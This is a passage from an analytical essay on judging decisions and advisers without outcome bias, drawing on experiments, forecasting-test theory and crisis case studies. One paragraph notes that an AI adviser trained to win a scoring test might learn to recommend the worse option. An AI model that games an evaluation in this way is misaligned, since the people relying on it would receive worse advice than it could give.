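Outcomes also affect whom people trust with the next decision. In another experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing which deck to draw from for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red, but less sense after a red one. So a classmate who switched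 after losing the first draw had decided better than one who switched after winning it. Yet among students who saw the classmate win both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and 1 became less willing. Among those who saw two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

### Professional reviewers

Experience might protect experts from the bias found in students and online volunteers. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, tested this with 112 practising anaesthetists. They took 21 real cases in which a patient had come to harm and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of a case and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

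The severity of the harm significantly changed the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the harm was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. These reviewers were specialists judging routine work in their own field. Foreign policy experts have far less settled standards to apply, so it would be surprising if they were much less influenced by outcomes.

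### Hindsight

Outcome bias changes the rating of a decision even when everyone agrees on the odds. Hindsight bias makes people who know what happened believe that it was more foreseeable than it was. The two can add up in a real review, because reviewers may first exaggerate how likely the failure looked and then mark the decision down for the failure as well.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic demonstration. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of obscure events, including an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the description. The others also read that one of four possible outcomes had occurred, and most of these reports were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

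Students who were not told how the conflict ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The average for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who were not, and the average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

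The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The description included the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A similar effect may influence judgments of the Cuban missile crisis. The CIA photograph of a Soviet rocket launcher looks like a clear warning to anyone who knows that nuclear warheads were on the island. Kennedy's advisers saw it among many other pieces of intelligence and did not know which would matter.

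Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect in 890 people (d = 0.60), Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, also reported a failed replication. Low statistical power can produce a null result, so the two failures don't disprove the effect Chen and colleagues found, but the effect may depend more on the materials and participants than the original study suggested.

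### When the outcome is fair evidence

Reviewers can still sometimes learn from outcomes. Baron and Hershey distinguish between what only the decision-maker knew, what only the reviewer knows, and what both know. If the decision-maker had information or reasons that the reviewer cannot see, the outcome is a clue to what they were. This clue is most useful when the people under review have a motive to misrepresent what they knew, as governments often do.

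Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, later used this point to argue that other studies in which people judge by outcomes had not shown that doing so is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, a logical fallacy. In its plain form, the fallacy is to reason that because bad decisions lead to bad results and this result was bad, the decision was bad.

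Bayes's rule shows what each side gets right. Take the failure rates from earlier, 20% for good decisions and 40% for bad ones, and suppose that a reviewer who has seen no file thinks that a decision was as likely to be good as bad. After a failure,

P(good | failure) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 33%.

The failure is evidence that the decision was bad, as Hershey and Baron would say. But if 95% of such decisions are good, the probability that this one was good is still about 90% after the failure, so it would be a fallacy to conclude that it was probably bad. How much the outcome should change a reviewer's judgment depends on how much the reviewer could already tell from the file about the quality of the decision.

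| Probability that the decision was good, judging by the file | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 33% |
| 90% | 92% | 82% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

We can also put these figures on the rating scale. Suppose a good decision deserves +2 and a bad one −2, and reviewers report the average of the two, weighted by probability. A reviewer with no file should then rate a success about 0.95 points above a failure. For a reviewer who was 90% sure, the gap should be about 0.42. In the bypass case the gap should be zero, because 8% of patients die however carefully the physician decided. The participants in the replication left a gap of 1.36 for the physician, which is larger than this example would justify even for a reviewer who knew only the outcome.

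When disasters are rare, the occurrence of one is much stronger evidence about a decision than its absence. If a good decision carries a 1% risk of disaster and a bad one 2%, a disaster lowers the probability that the decision was good from 50% to 33%, but the absence of one raises it only to 50.3%.

### Remedies that don't work well

The easiest remedy is to ask reviewers to disregard the outcome. Fischhoff tried this by telling students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 percentage points more likely than did students who hadn't been told it, compared with 10.8 points without the instruction. Asking them to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome reduced the difference only to 8.7 points. Neither reduction was statistically significant.

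Bringing in outsiders does not seem to solve the problem either. In *Understanding outcome bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) ran an experiment in which people judged another person's effort, which they could see perfectly. Luck in the result still influenced the judges, and independent third parties showed the bias too. When the judges could choose whether to learn about luck, they did not avoid the information. When the people being judged controlled that information, they used it to reduce their punishment, which is a good reason not to let a leader's own staff decide what reviewers see.

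Drawing attention to the reasoning behind a decision may reduce outcome bias somewhat. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced the bias by making the decision-maker's intentions more prominent before people gave their ratings.

### Keeping the outcome out

It is more reliable to hide the outcome from reviewers until they have rated the decision, which an organiser can do by removing the ending from the file. If the file is thorough, reviewers lose little, as the table above shows. If it is thin, they lose a useful clue, so the organiser can ask for a blind rating, reveal the outcome, ask for a second rating and inspect the change. Under the failure rates used above, a reviewer who learns that the decision failed can reasonably lower their confidence that it was good from 90% to 82%. A drop from 90% to 50% would be reasonable only if bad decisions failed nine times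 as often as good ones.

A file compiled by someone who knows the outcome can still hint at it, even if the outcome itself has been removed. An archivist preparing a file today on whether to invade Cuba would surely include the photograph of the rocket launcher, and reviewers would infer from its presence among 30 selected documents that it mattered. The remedy is to freeze the file on the day of the decision, before anyone knows which papers will prove important.

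A frozen file also has to record who had seen what. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how caveats can disappear as analysis moves up an organisation. An analyst may write, with moderate confidence, that an option is best if demand holds up and a supplier stays available. After a summary or two, the executive may read only that the analysis identifies the option as optimal. Hill's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. If the file contains only the analyst's version, reviewers will blame the leader for ignoring a warning the leader never received. They may miss a failure by the staff, or by an AI system that wrote the summary, if it contains only the leader's version.

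Better still, reviewers can rate the decision before anyone knows the outcome. They must write their ratings down, because they won't remember them accurately. Fischhoff describes a study he ran with Ruth Beyth, in which people estimated the chances of various events on Richard Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked weeks or months later to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. A government could appoint a few people with security clearance to rate major decisions within days and seal the results. The obstacles are mostly political, since few leaders want a critical assessment on file while the policy is still under way.

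None of these methods works retrospectively for a famous decision. A reviewer who reads about a superpower that finds a rival's missiles on a nearby island will recognise the case, even if the organiser changes the names. Changing enough details to disguise it would also change the decision. Even a reviewer who had never heard of the crisis would know that it did not end in full-scale nuclear war, because they live in the world that followed. Fischhoff avoided this problem by choosing events so obscure that he could invent their endings, but this is impossible for the decisions that people most want to assess.

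### Machine reviewers in Go

Computers can review decisions very well in some settings, and the board game Go is about as favourable as any. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and programs now play far better than any human. A program can estimate the chance of winning after the move a player made and after the move it rates best, even if that move was never played. If the player's move leaves a 55% chance and the best move would have left 62%, the player's move scores 7 percentage points below the best. The score is the same whether the player goes on to win or lose, so it has no outcome bias.

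Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used this method on more than 5.8 million moves by professional players over 71 years. They found that the quality of play improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before, and these became better on average. The program's estimates assume strong play by both sides, so they may undervalue a move that exploits a particular opponent's weakness. With that reservation, the method measures decision quality directly, and the study covers enough decisions to detect small changes.

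A program can score a move in a game because it can play out the position to the end and find out who wins. Nobody can do that with a diplomatic crisis, so if a program scored Kennedy's blockade as a 7-point loss, that figure would reflect the assumptions in its model of the Soviet leadership.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read almost any file, so they don't need a board or fixed rules. But they have no way to check their answers, so researchers often compare them with human experts. Doshi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, using business models, the plans by which companies intend to make money. One study used 60 business models generated by an AI system, and another used 60 entered in a competition. Several language models and human experts ranked them. The language models' individual evaluations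 were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined many of them, the resulting rankings tended to resemble those of the experts.

This is useful if the aim is to get something like an expert panel's opinion cheaply. It doesn't show that the language models can pick businesses that will succeed, because they were judged against expert opinion. Suppose the experts' scores correlate at 0.3 with eventual success, and the model's scores correlate at 0.8 with the experts'. The model's own correlation with success could then be anything from about −0.33, which is worse than chance, to 0.81, which is much better than the experts. Closer agreement with the experts would only narrow this range towards their 0.3. Averaging many evaluations removes random inconsistency, but leaves any error that all of them share.

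Expert ratings are an especially poor standard for judging past decisions if the experts knew the outcomes. A language model trained or selected to match the anaesthetists in Caplan's study would learn to rate care lower when the patient suffered permanent harm, and its agreement with human reviewers would rise as it picked up their bias.

Blinding a language model is also hard, because deleting the ending from a case file doesn't remove it from the model. The model's training text includes accounts of how the missile crisis ended and decades of argument about who deserved the credit. With obscure or invented cases, though, a developer can test for outcome bias more cleanly than Baron and Hershey could. The developer can have the model rate the same file with a good ending, a bad ending and no ending, using separate sessions so that earlier answers don't carry over, and can repeat this for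 thousands of cases. The three ratings should be the same on average if the file contains every relevant fact, and should differ by no more than Bayes's rule allows if it leaves something out.

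## What happens when advisers are kept or dropped by their results

Keeping the advisers whose advice worked and replacing the others is simpler than reviewing advice without knowing the outcome. But this seemingly fair method can leave a leader with advisers whose policies carry a risk that has not yet shown up in the results.

### Hidden risk

Suppose an adviser's policy has a 95% chance of succeeding each year and otherwise ends in disaster. One example might be threatening force in every dispute, which wins concessions until a rival refuses to back down. About 60% of advisers with such a policy will have a clean record after ten years (0.95¹⁰). An adviser who serves only four years has an 81% chance of leaving before the disaster.

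A leader might start with 100 advisers of this kind and 100 careful ones whose policies never end in disaster. If the leader dismisses people only after a disaster, about 60 risky advisers and all 100 careful ones remain after ten years, which is a modest improvement. But risky policies often do better in good years. If a careful policy gains 1 point a year, while a risky one gains 2 points in a good year and loses 50 in a disaster, the risky policy loses 0.6 points a year on average (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50). After ten years, though, the 60 remaining risky advisers have 20 points each and the careful ones have 10. A leader who promotes the top 50 will promote only risky advisers, and about 20 of them will have a disaster in the next ten years.

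Anyone who studied the records of those 50 would conclude that they should take the risk. Stanford's business school reports that the organisational researcher Jerker Denrell asked some "best practices" experts whether they had studied failures as well as successes (Stanford GSB, 2004). They said they hadn't, because they were interested in success.

### Near misses

A risky policy often gives warning before it fails. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that organisations count these events as successes and feel safer afterwards, even though the calculated risk has not fallen. Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, foam debris had regularly struck shuttles during launch, and those shuttles had returned safely.

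In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied responses to near misses using scenarios about a household and a Caribbean cruise threatened by hurricanes, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and made riskier decisions. But near misses can also prompt people to act, so their effect depends largely on how an organisation describes them.

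Suppose a leader thinks a policy is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A dangerous policy produces a near miss in 20% of years and a disaster in 5%, while a safe one produces a near miss in 2% and never a disaster. After a year with a near miss but no disaster, the leader should raise the probability that the policy is dangerous from 50% to 91%. A leader who records only disasters would lower it to 49%.

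### Bold forecasts that came true

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor forecasting ability, which they measure by average accuracy over many forecasts. Extreme events are rare, so forecasters who consider all the available information seldom predict them. Forecasters who rely on intuition or overreact to a few signals predict them more often, and so get more of them right.

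Suppose a crash happens in 5% of years. A careful forecaster predicts 20% of the crashes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other years. A careless one predicts a crash in 40% of years, at random. The careful forecaster is right 95% of the time and the careless one 59%. But if there are equal numbers of each, two-thirds of those who predict any given crash will be careless.

Denrell and Fang support the argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. In the Journal data, the experts who had major successes by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. A critic on the trading website Daily Speculations objects that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005. The objection is reasonable because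 forecasts made over three years depend on the same few economic surprises.

The obvious remedy is to score every forecast, including the false alarms. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasters only on extreme events is bound to discredit skilful ones when the data are noisy. However, average accuracy may not be what a leader needs. If missing a war does far more harm than a false alarm, an adviser who warns too often can be more useful than one who rarely warns, as long as the warnings contain some information, which the careless forecaster's do not.

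### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Scoring every forecast may not be enough if the forecaster knows how the test works. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers a forecaster who repeatedly states probabilities for the next outcome and then sees what happens. A test is any rule that turns the record into a pass or a fail. Sandroni proved that if someone who states the true probabilities is almost sure to pass a test, then someone who knows nothing about the process can also produce forecasts that are almost sure to pass it, whatever happens.

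The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities could pass the test by stating them. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, then implies that a forecaster without that knowledge can do as well by drawing forecasts at random from a suitable probability distribution. Ignorant forecasters can use this method to pass tests such as calibration, which checks whether stated probabilities match actual frequencies. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys many such results.

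They show that a test can be gamed in principle, not that real pundits know how to do it. Some tests also avoid the problem. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, constructed one that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing, assuming that the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a test that compares two experts, one who knows the true process and one who is uninformed. Either the test identifies the informed expert, or the two experts' forecasts are close together.

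### When only the chosen option has a result

Comparing forecasters works because they forecast the same events. But a government and its opposition often recommend different actions, and the public sees only the outcome of the government's choice. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether the public could still work out from many such decisions which side knows more.

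In his model, each round offers n options. The government chooses one, and an adviser, such as the opposition, recommends one. The public sees both choices and the result u of the government's option, a number that is at least 1 and higher for better results.

One side is "more informed" if it knows everything the other side knows and something else that matters. Let V be the average result a side could get by always choosing the best option given what it knows. The extra knowledge matters if

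V(more informed) > V(less informed) + ε

in every round, where ε is some fixed positive amount. Knowledge that never changes the best choice doesn't count.

If both sides choose what they think is best, their choices may not reveal who knows more. In Babichenko's example, a safe option is always worth 2, and a risky one is worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so the risky option is better when its chance of success is above 50%. The table shows two possible worlds that look identical to the public.

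| Share of rounds | Government chooses | Adviser recommends | Chance of success if the adviser knows more | Chance of success if the government knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Safe | Safe | 0% | 40% |
| One third | Safe | Risky | 80% | 40% |
| One third | Risky | Risky | 80% | 80% |

The sides disagree only in the middle row. In that row, the adviser is right in one world and wrong in the other, but the government chooses the safe option, so nobody finds out. The public sees the risky option tried only in the last row, where it succeeds 80% of the time in both worlds.

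### Babichenko's scoring rule

Babichenko instead assumes that both sides care only about winning the public's verdict. He mainly studies scoring tests, which give each round a number based on the two choices and the result. A positive long-run average means that the government wins, and a negative one means that the adviser wins. His rule is

score = u if the two choices match, and −u/(n − 1) if they differ.

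An average of zero counts as a win for the government. The government therefore tries to match the adviser's choice, and the adviser tries to avoid a match. Matching is harder when there are more options, so the rule divides the penalty by n − 1.

Suppose there are two options, worth 9 and 1, and both sides know which is which.

| | Adviser picks the 9 | Adviser picks the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government picks the 9** | 9 | −9 |
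| **Government picks the 1** | −1 | 1 |

If the government picks the better option with probability x, its average score is 10x − 1 when the adviser also picks that option, and 1 − 10x when the adviser picks the other. The adviser will pick the option that gives the government the lower score. The government can avoid a negative score only by setting x = 1/10, which makes both scores zero. So a government trying to score well on the test takes the better option one time in ten. Its average result is 1.8, compared with 5 from tossing a coin and 9 from choosing the better option every time.

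The rule can still identify the better-informed side, because the government can keep its score at zero only if it knows which option is worth 9. Suppose each option is equally likely to be the better one in any round, and only the adviser knows which is better. The adviser can name the worse option every time, while the government has to guess. The government then scores −9 half the time and +1 half the time, an average of −4, so the adviser wins. If only the government knows, it can keep its average at zero and win the tie.

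### What the tests can and cannot do

Babichenko proves that this rule identifies the more informed side in the long run if both sides choose at the same time. The result holds for any number of options, even if the options and the information change from round to round.

No scoring test works in general if one side sees the other's choice before making its own, whichever side goes first. Roughly, a working test would need a score that changed sign exactly when one option became better than the other. Which option is better depends on the results of both, but the score can use only the result of the one the government chose. This is a problem in practice because, as Babichenko notes, oppositions usually respond to what governments have already decided.

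There is an exception when one option is safe, with a known result c, the other is risky, with result u, and the adviser speaks first. The score is 0 if the government plays safe. If it takes the risk, the score is u − c when the adviser recommended safety and c − u when the adviser recommended the risk. Positive scores favour the government, and the adviser wins ties. A better-informed adviser can then win by giving honest advice. A better-informed government can win by taking the risk whenever it knows that the advice is wrong and playing safe otherwise, so it will sometimes take a risk it knows to be bad to show that the adviser was wrong to recommend it. If the government chooses first, no scoring test works even with a safe option, because an adviser who knows that the government was too cautious cannot prove it.

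The third result concerns welfare, the benefit the public gets from the decisions. With two options and simultaneous choices, no scoring test can both identify the more informed side and guarantee more welfare than a coin toss, which guarantees half of what is attainable.

To see why, suppose the safe option is worth 100 and the risky one is worth either 1 or 1,000,000. The government should take the risk if the chance of the million is 1% and play safe if there is no chance of it. But under a scoring test that identifies the more informed side, the government has to randomise, and its probability of taking the risk can change only gradually as the odds change. If it takes the risk more than half the time when the chance is 1%, it will also take it at least 49.7% of the time when there is no chance, and will then get only about half of the 100 it would get by playing safe.

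This is a worst case. Under Babichenko's rule, the government would still get 94% of the best result on average if the options were worth 9 and 8. The test does the most harm when one option is much better than the other, which is also when the public most needs a good decision.

### How far the model applies

The results apply to a very long run of decisions. Babichenko also gives a version that stops after T rounds, in which the government wins unless its total score is below −T^(3/4). If a better-informed adviser gains only 0.1 points a round on average, the government's expected total doesn't fall below that threshold until after 10,000 rounds. Over a short run, a fully informed government can also lose to a less informed adviser. In the example with options worth 9 and 1, a fully informed government that takes the better option one time in ten would lose about a quarter of the time over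 20 rounds to an adviser who tosses a coin.

The advantage in information also has to be steady and one-sided. If a president has better intelligence reports but the opposition understands the rival country better, neither side counts as more informed and the theorems do not apply. Results have to arrive immediately too, and Babichenko expects delays to make the problem harder.

The assumption that both sides care only about winning is deliberately extreme. Most governments presumably care about both their results and their reputation, and it is unclear how well the test would work for them. Babichenko shows that a test outside the scoring class could reconcile the two aims when both sides choose at the same time. It would compare the sides only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and give the government a small reward for good results in all the others. In an endless series, the testing rounds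 become a negligible share of the total, but a government with 20 major decisions would be tested on only four.

A more practical solution is to ask for forecasts as well as choices. The government and the adviser each predict the result of the option the government chooses, and the side with the smaller average squared error wins. An adviser who does not yet know the government's choice gives a forecast for every option. Babichenko argues that the more informed side would win. In the table above, however, the two sides would tie if the adviser knew more, because the adviser's extra knowledge concerns only rounds in which the government plays safe. The rule would therefore have to award ties to the adviser.

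### Recording an AI system's advice

Babichenko doesn't discuss AI advisers, so this is an inference from his results. To find out whether an AI system knows more than the leader it advises, an organisation should record the system's recommendation before the system has any information about the leader's choice. The leader should also write down a choice before seeing the recommendation, as in the paired comparison described earlier. Otherwise one is responding to the other, and in general no scoring test can identify which is better informed.

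If the leader and the AI system are both trying to choose well, a record of their choices may not be enough, as the example with the safe and risky options shows. The organisation should therefore also record each one's forecast for every option, so that it can score the forecasts for the option the leader picks. Training the AI system to win a test like Babichenko's would be a mistake, because the system might learn to recommend the worse option.

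## Scoring how a decision was made

Scoring how a leader reached a decision doesn't require waiting for a long record of results, but the score is useful only if a better process makes good results more likely. Most researchers who have looked for this link have found it, but their scorers usually already knew how the decisions had turned out.

### Two checklists

The decision analysts Ronald Howard and Carl Spetzler, with their colleagues, divide a good decision into six elements:

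- Frame: the decision-maker is working on the right problem.
- Alternatives: there are several options that really differ and that someone could carry out.
- Information: the facts are relevant and reliable, with probabilities for whatever is uncertain.
- Values: the decision-maker has said what matters and how much of one aim to give up for another.
- Reasoning: the choice follows logically from the alternatives, information and values.
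- Commitment: the people who have to act will follow through.

The decision-makers rate each element from 0% to 100%, where 100% means that more work would not be worthwhile. The overall score is the lowest of the six ratings, because comparing bad options well still leads to a bad choice. A decision rated 90% on five elements and 30% on alternatives scores 30%, although its ratings average 80%. This rule magnifies rating errors. If every element deserves 80% and each rating is off by about 10 points at random, the lowest of the six will average about 67%.

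The other checklist grew out of research on advisory groups. In *Group think*, the psychologist Irving Janis describes what happens when a close-knit group wants agreement so much that it stops weighing the alternatives realistically. He and Leon Mann listed seven defects in the decisions of such groups, which Aldag and Fuller (1993) reproduce in *Beyond Fiasco*. A scorer counts the defects, so scores run from 0 (best) to 7 (worst). Unlike Howard and Spetzler's checklist, this one doesn't cover whether anyone put sensible probabilities on the outcomes, but it has a separate item for contingency plans.

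### The missile crisis on Janis's list

Janis cited the Cuban missile crisis as an example of good group decision-making, but the choice of a blockade scores lower on the evidence now available.

| Defect | Evidence | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete survey of alternatives | The ExComm compared air strikes, an invasion and a blockade, but passed over a private approach to Khrushchev | Yes |
| Incomplete survey of objectives | Nobody at the top explicitly asked what Kennedy owed to people in other countries | Yes |
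| Failure to re-examine the preferred choice | Advisers pointed out that a blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and the group discussed this | No |
| Failure to re-examine rejected alternatives | Kennedy asked about the air strike again after he had come to favour the blockade | No |
| Poor information search | Kennedy ordered more spy flights, but the CIA's estimate of Soviet troop numbers was far too low | Arguable |
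| Selective bias in processing information | McNamara said on the first day that the missiles hardly changed the military balance, and the group spent little time on the point | Arguable |
| Failure to develop contingency plans | The armed forces prepared to bomb and invade if the blockade failed | No |

The total is between two and four, depending on where the decision begins and ends. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, describes McCauley's analysis, which splits the crisis into two decisions. The group first agreed quickly that it needed a tough military response, and McCauley classed this as groupthink. It then carefully considered what form the response should take. A scorer who marks only the second decision would drop the first defect, because private diplomacy was no longer being considered. The CIA's photograph of a rocket launcher, which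 nobody followed up, doesn't count against either decision, because Kennedy saw it after he had announced the blockade.

Scorers can differ even when they agree on which decision they are marking. Esser reports two scorings of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after take-off in 1986. Moorhead, Ference and Neck found five of the seven defects, and Esser found all seven. They disagreed about whether the managers had surveyed their objectives and considered the risks. The two scorings match on 71% of the items, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero. A scorer who marks all seven defects as present will match 71% of the marks of any scorer who finds five, whichever five they are.

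### Process and results in 19 crises

In *Decision Making during International Crises* (1987), Herek, Janis and Huth tested whether Janis's seven defects go with bad results by looking for them in how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises from 1947 to 1973. Outside experts rated how each crisis affected America's vital interests and international conflict. Crises in which the decision-making had more defects tended to end worse for the United States and to increase conflict.

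With only 19 crises, the correlation between defects and results has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only a strong link could have shown up. Even if the observed correlation were 0.6, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.83.

The people scoring the process worked from historical accounts of famous crises, so they almost certainly knew how each one ended. Having other people rate the results reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose that process and results are unrelated, that half the crises ended well and half badly, and that the true number of defects has a standard deviation of two. If scorers miss one defect when a crisis ended well and count one too many when it ended badly, their scores will correlate with the results at about 0.45, which is almost statistically significant.

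Historical accounts can create the same illusion even if the scorers are scrupulous. Participants tend to write memoirs about their careful deliberations after a success, and to leak stories about who ignored the warnings after a failure. A scorer who worked only from the early accounts of the missile crisis would have relied heavily on Kennedy's admirers.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, centred his criticism on the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises. He argued that new evidence made the sources for it look incomplete, and he questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which concentrated on the methods for reassessing such a case.

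Rescoring one crisis can matter in a sample this small. Suppose the original correlation was 0.6, the average crisis had three defects with a standard deviation of two, and the missile crisis ended 1.5 standard deviations better than average. Changing its score from no defects to four would cut the correlation to about 0.47. That would still be barely significant, so Welch's argument about this one crisis need not overturn the finding. The more serious worry is that the other 18 scores may be no more reliable if historians had the best documented crisis wrong.

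### More cases and more variables

*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) extended the research to 31 cases from 1975 to 1993. The researchers defined each feature of the decision process, then scored the cases from detailed histories. The definitions left them less room to be swayed by how a case ended, but they still read about the ending. Twenty-one foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. Better-structured groups and better handling of information were associated with better outcomes for the national interest and less conflict. The situation the group faced made very little difference.

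This last finding matters because an easy crisis could produce both a calm, thorough discussion and a good result, without one causing the other. That explanation looks weaker if the difficulty of the situation hardly affects the result.

Schafer and Crichlow's book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, covers 39 cases under nine administrations and reaches much the same conclusion. Fulton (2010), a former American diplomat who reviewed the book, counts 37 explanatory variables: 11 about the situation, 11 about the group's structure, eight about its process and seven about the leader's psychology. Only one of the situational variables was significant.

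Thirty-seven variables is a lot for 39 cases. A regression that included them all would explain about 97% of the variation even if every number were random, so researchers have to test them in smaller sets. Testing each against two kinds of result makes 74 tests, and about four of those would be significant by chance. Fulton admires the book but complains that its authors were reluctant to give up their model where the statistics did not support it. He also objects that they studied only one side, a problem they acknowledge. Kennedy's process could have been just as good and the result far worse if Khrushchev's process had been worse.

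*Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (Keller, Yang and James, 2022) examines how severe the violence used by the United States was and how central it was to the American response, rather than using expert ratings of success. The study added information about leaders' traits, the structure of their advisory groups and the political context to every American case in a large database of international crises. These variables helped to explain both measures of violence, even after allowing for differences in power and the setting of the conflict. The level of violence is easier to agree on than the national interest, but it is a poor measure of decision quality because a leader can be wrong to use force or wrong not to.

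Outside government, the link is less clear. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied 30 teams facing impending crises and found that defects in decision-making did not significantly predict performance. One group of groupthink symptoms was associated with better performance. A study of 30 teams would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about 36% of the time, so the first result is weak evidence against a link. The second is harder to reconcile with Janis's theory, because low power doesn't explain a significant result in the direction opposite to the one he predicted.

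### A survey of 1,048 business decisions

Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony asked managers about 1,048 major business decisions from the previous five years, such as mergers, new products and large capital expenditures. In *Case for behavioral strategy* (2010), a McKinsey Quarterly article, they concluded that process (how managers used the analysis and reached the decision) mattered six times as much as the detailed analysis itself.

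The gap in returns is much smaller. Companies in the top quarter on process had a return on investment 6.9 percentage points higher than those in the bottom quarter, and the difference for analysis was 5.3 points. When two factors usually occur together, a regression can give them very different weights even if their differences in returns are similar. If the scores for process and analysis had a correlation of 0.69, these differences would produce weights in a ratio of six to one. The managers' answers fit this explanation, since almost no decision with a very strong process had very poor analysis. The results therefore don't show that a company can safely neglect analysis.

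The managers also described the process themselves, after they'd had time to see how the decision was working out. They may remember a frank debate if a merger succeeded and a boss who wouldn't listen if it failed. The large sample makes the estimates more precise but doesn't reduce this bias, because the same people reported on both the process and the outcome.

### Vietnam

Janis classed the escalation of the Vietnam War as groupthink. In *The Irony of Vietnam*, Gelb and Betts (1979) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the process. They argued that American policy failed but the decision-making system worked. Six administrations were convinced that the United States had to prevent a communist victory, and the system efficiently sustained an ever heavier commitment to that aim. In its account of a later edition, the publisher, Brookings, describes presidents who understood the risks,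 had clear aims, knew their allies' weaknesses and had no illusions about the outcome. Brookings also mentions a resolve in government that left no room for other perspectives.

On Janis's list, these presidents would score well on examining the risks of their preferred choice and badly on surveying the alternatives, a pattern that a total score hides. On the six elements, the fault lies mainly in the frame, because officials asked how to avoid losing South Vietnam instead of how much losing it would matter. The lowest-rating rule would catch this mistake only if the person rating the frame did not share the officials' conviction. An official in 1965 who shared it would probably have rated the frame highly.

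A policy can also fail without groupthink. Esser describes a study in which Tetlock and colleagues compared ten historical cases with ideal patterns of group behaviour. They confirmed Janis's verdict on Vietnam, but found that Jimmy Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran did not fit the groupthink pattern. Smith, however, had found all eight symptoms of groupthink in Carter's decision.

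### Noise audits

Some measures of process don't require knowing the results. One is the noise audit, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe in *Noise* (2021). An organisation has many of its professionals judge the same case separately, then measures how much their answers differ. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same customer to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

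A government could run a noise audit on a pending decision. Suppose five analysts read the same file and estimate the chance that an invasion will meet nuclear weapons as 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%. The average is 25%, and the noise is the spread around it, a standard deviation of about 17 points. A leader who happened to ask only the first analyst would get very different advice from one who asked only the last.

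The total error has two parts:

average squared error = noise² + bias².

Here bias is the gap between the average estimate, 25%, and the right one. If the right estimate was also 25%, the average squared error is 300, all of it noise. If it was 75%, the average squared error is 300 + 50² = 2,800. The audit measures the 300 but cannot measure the 2,500 that comes from bias. Five analysts who all said 5% would pass with no noise, so an organisation can improve its score by hiring people who think alike, which Janis warned against.

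### Consistency checks

An evaluator can also check whether one adviser's probabilities fit together. Suppose an adviser gives these four:

- There is a 30% chance that hardliners control the rival government.
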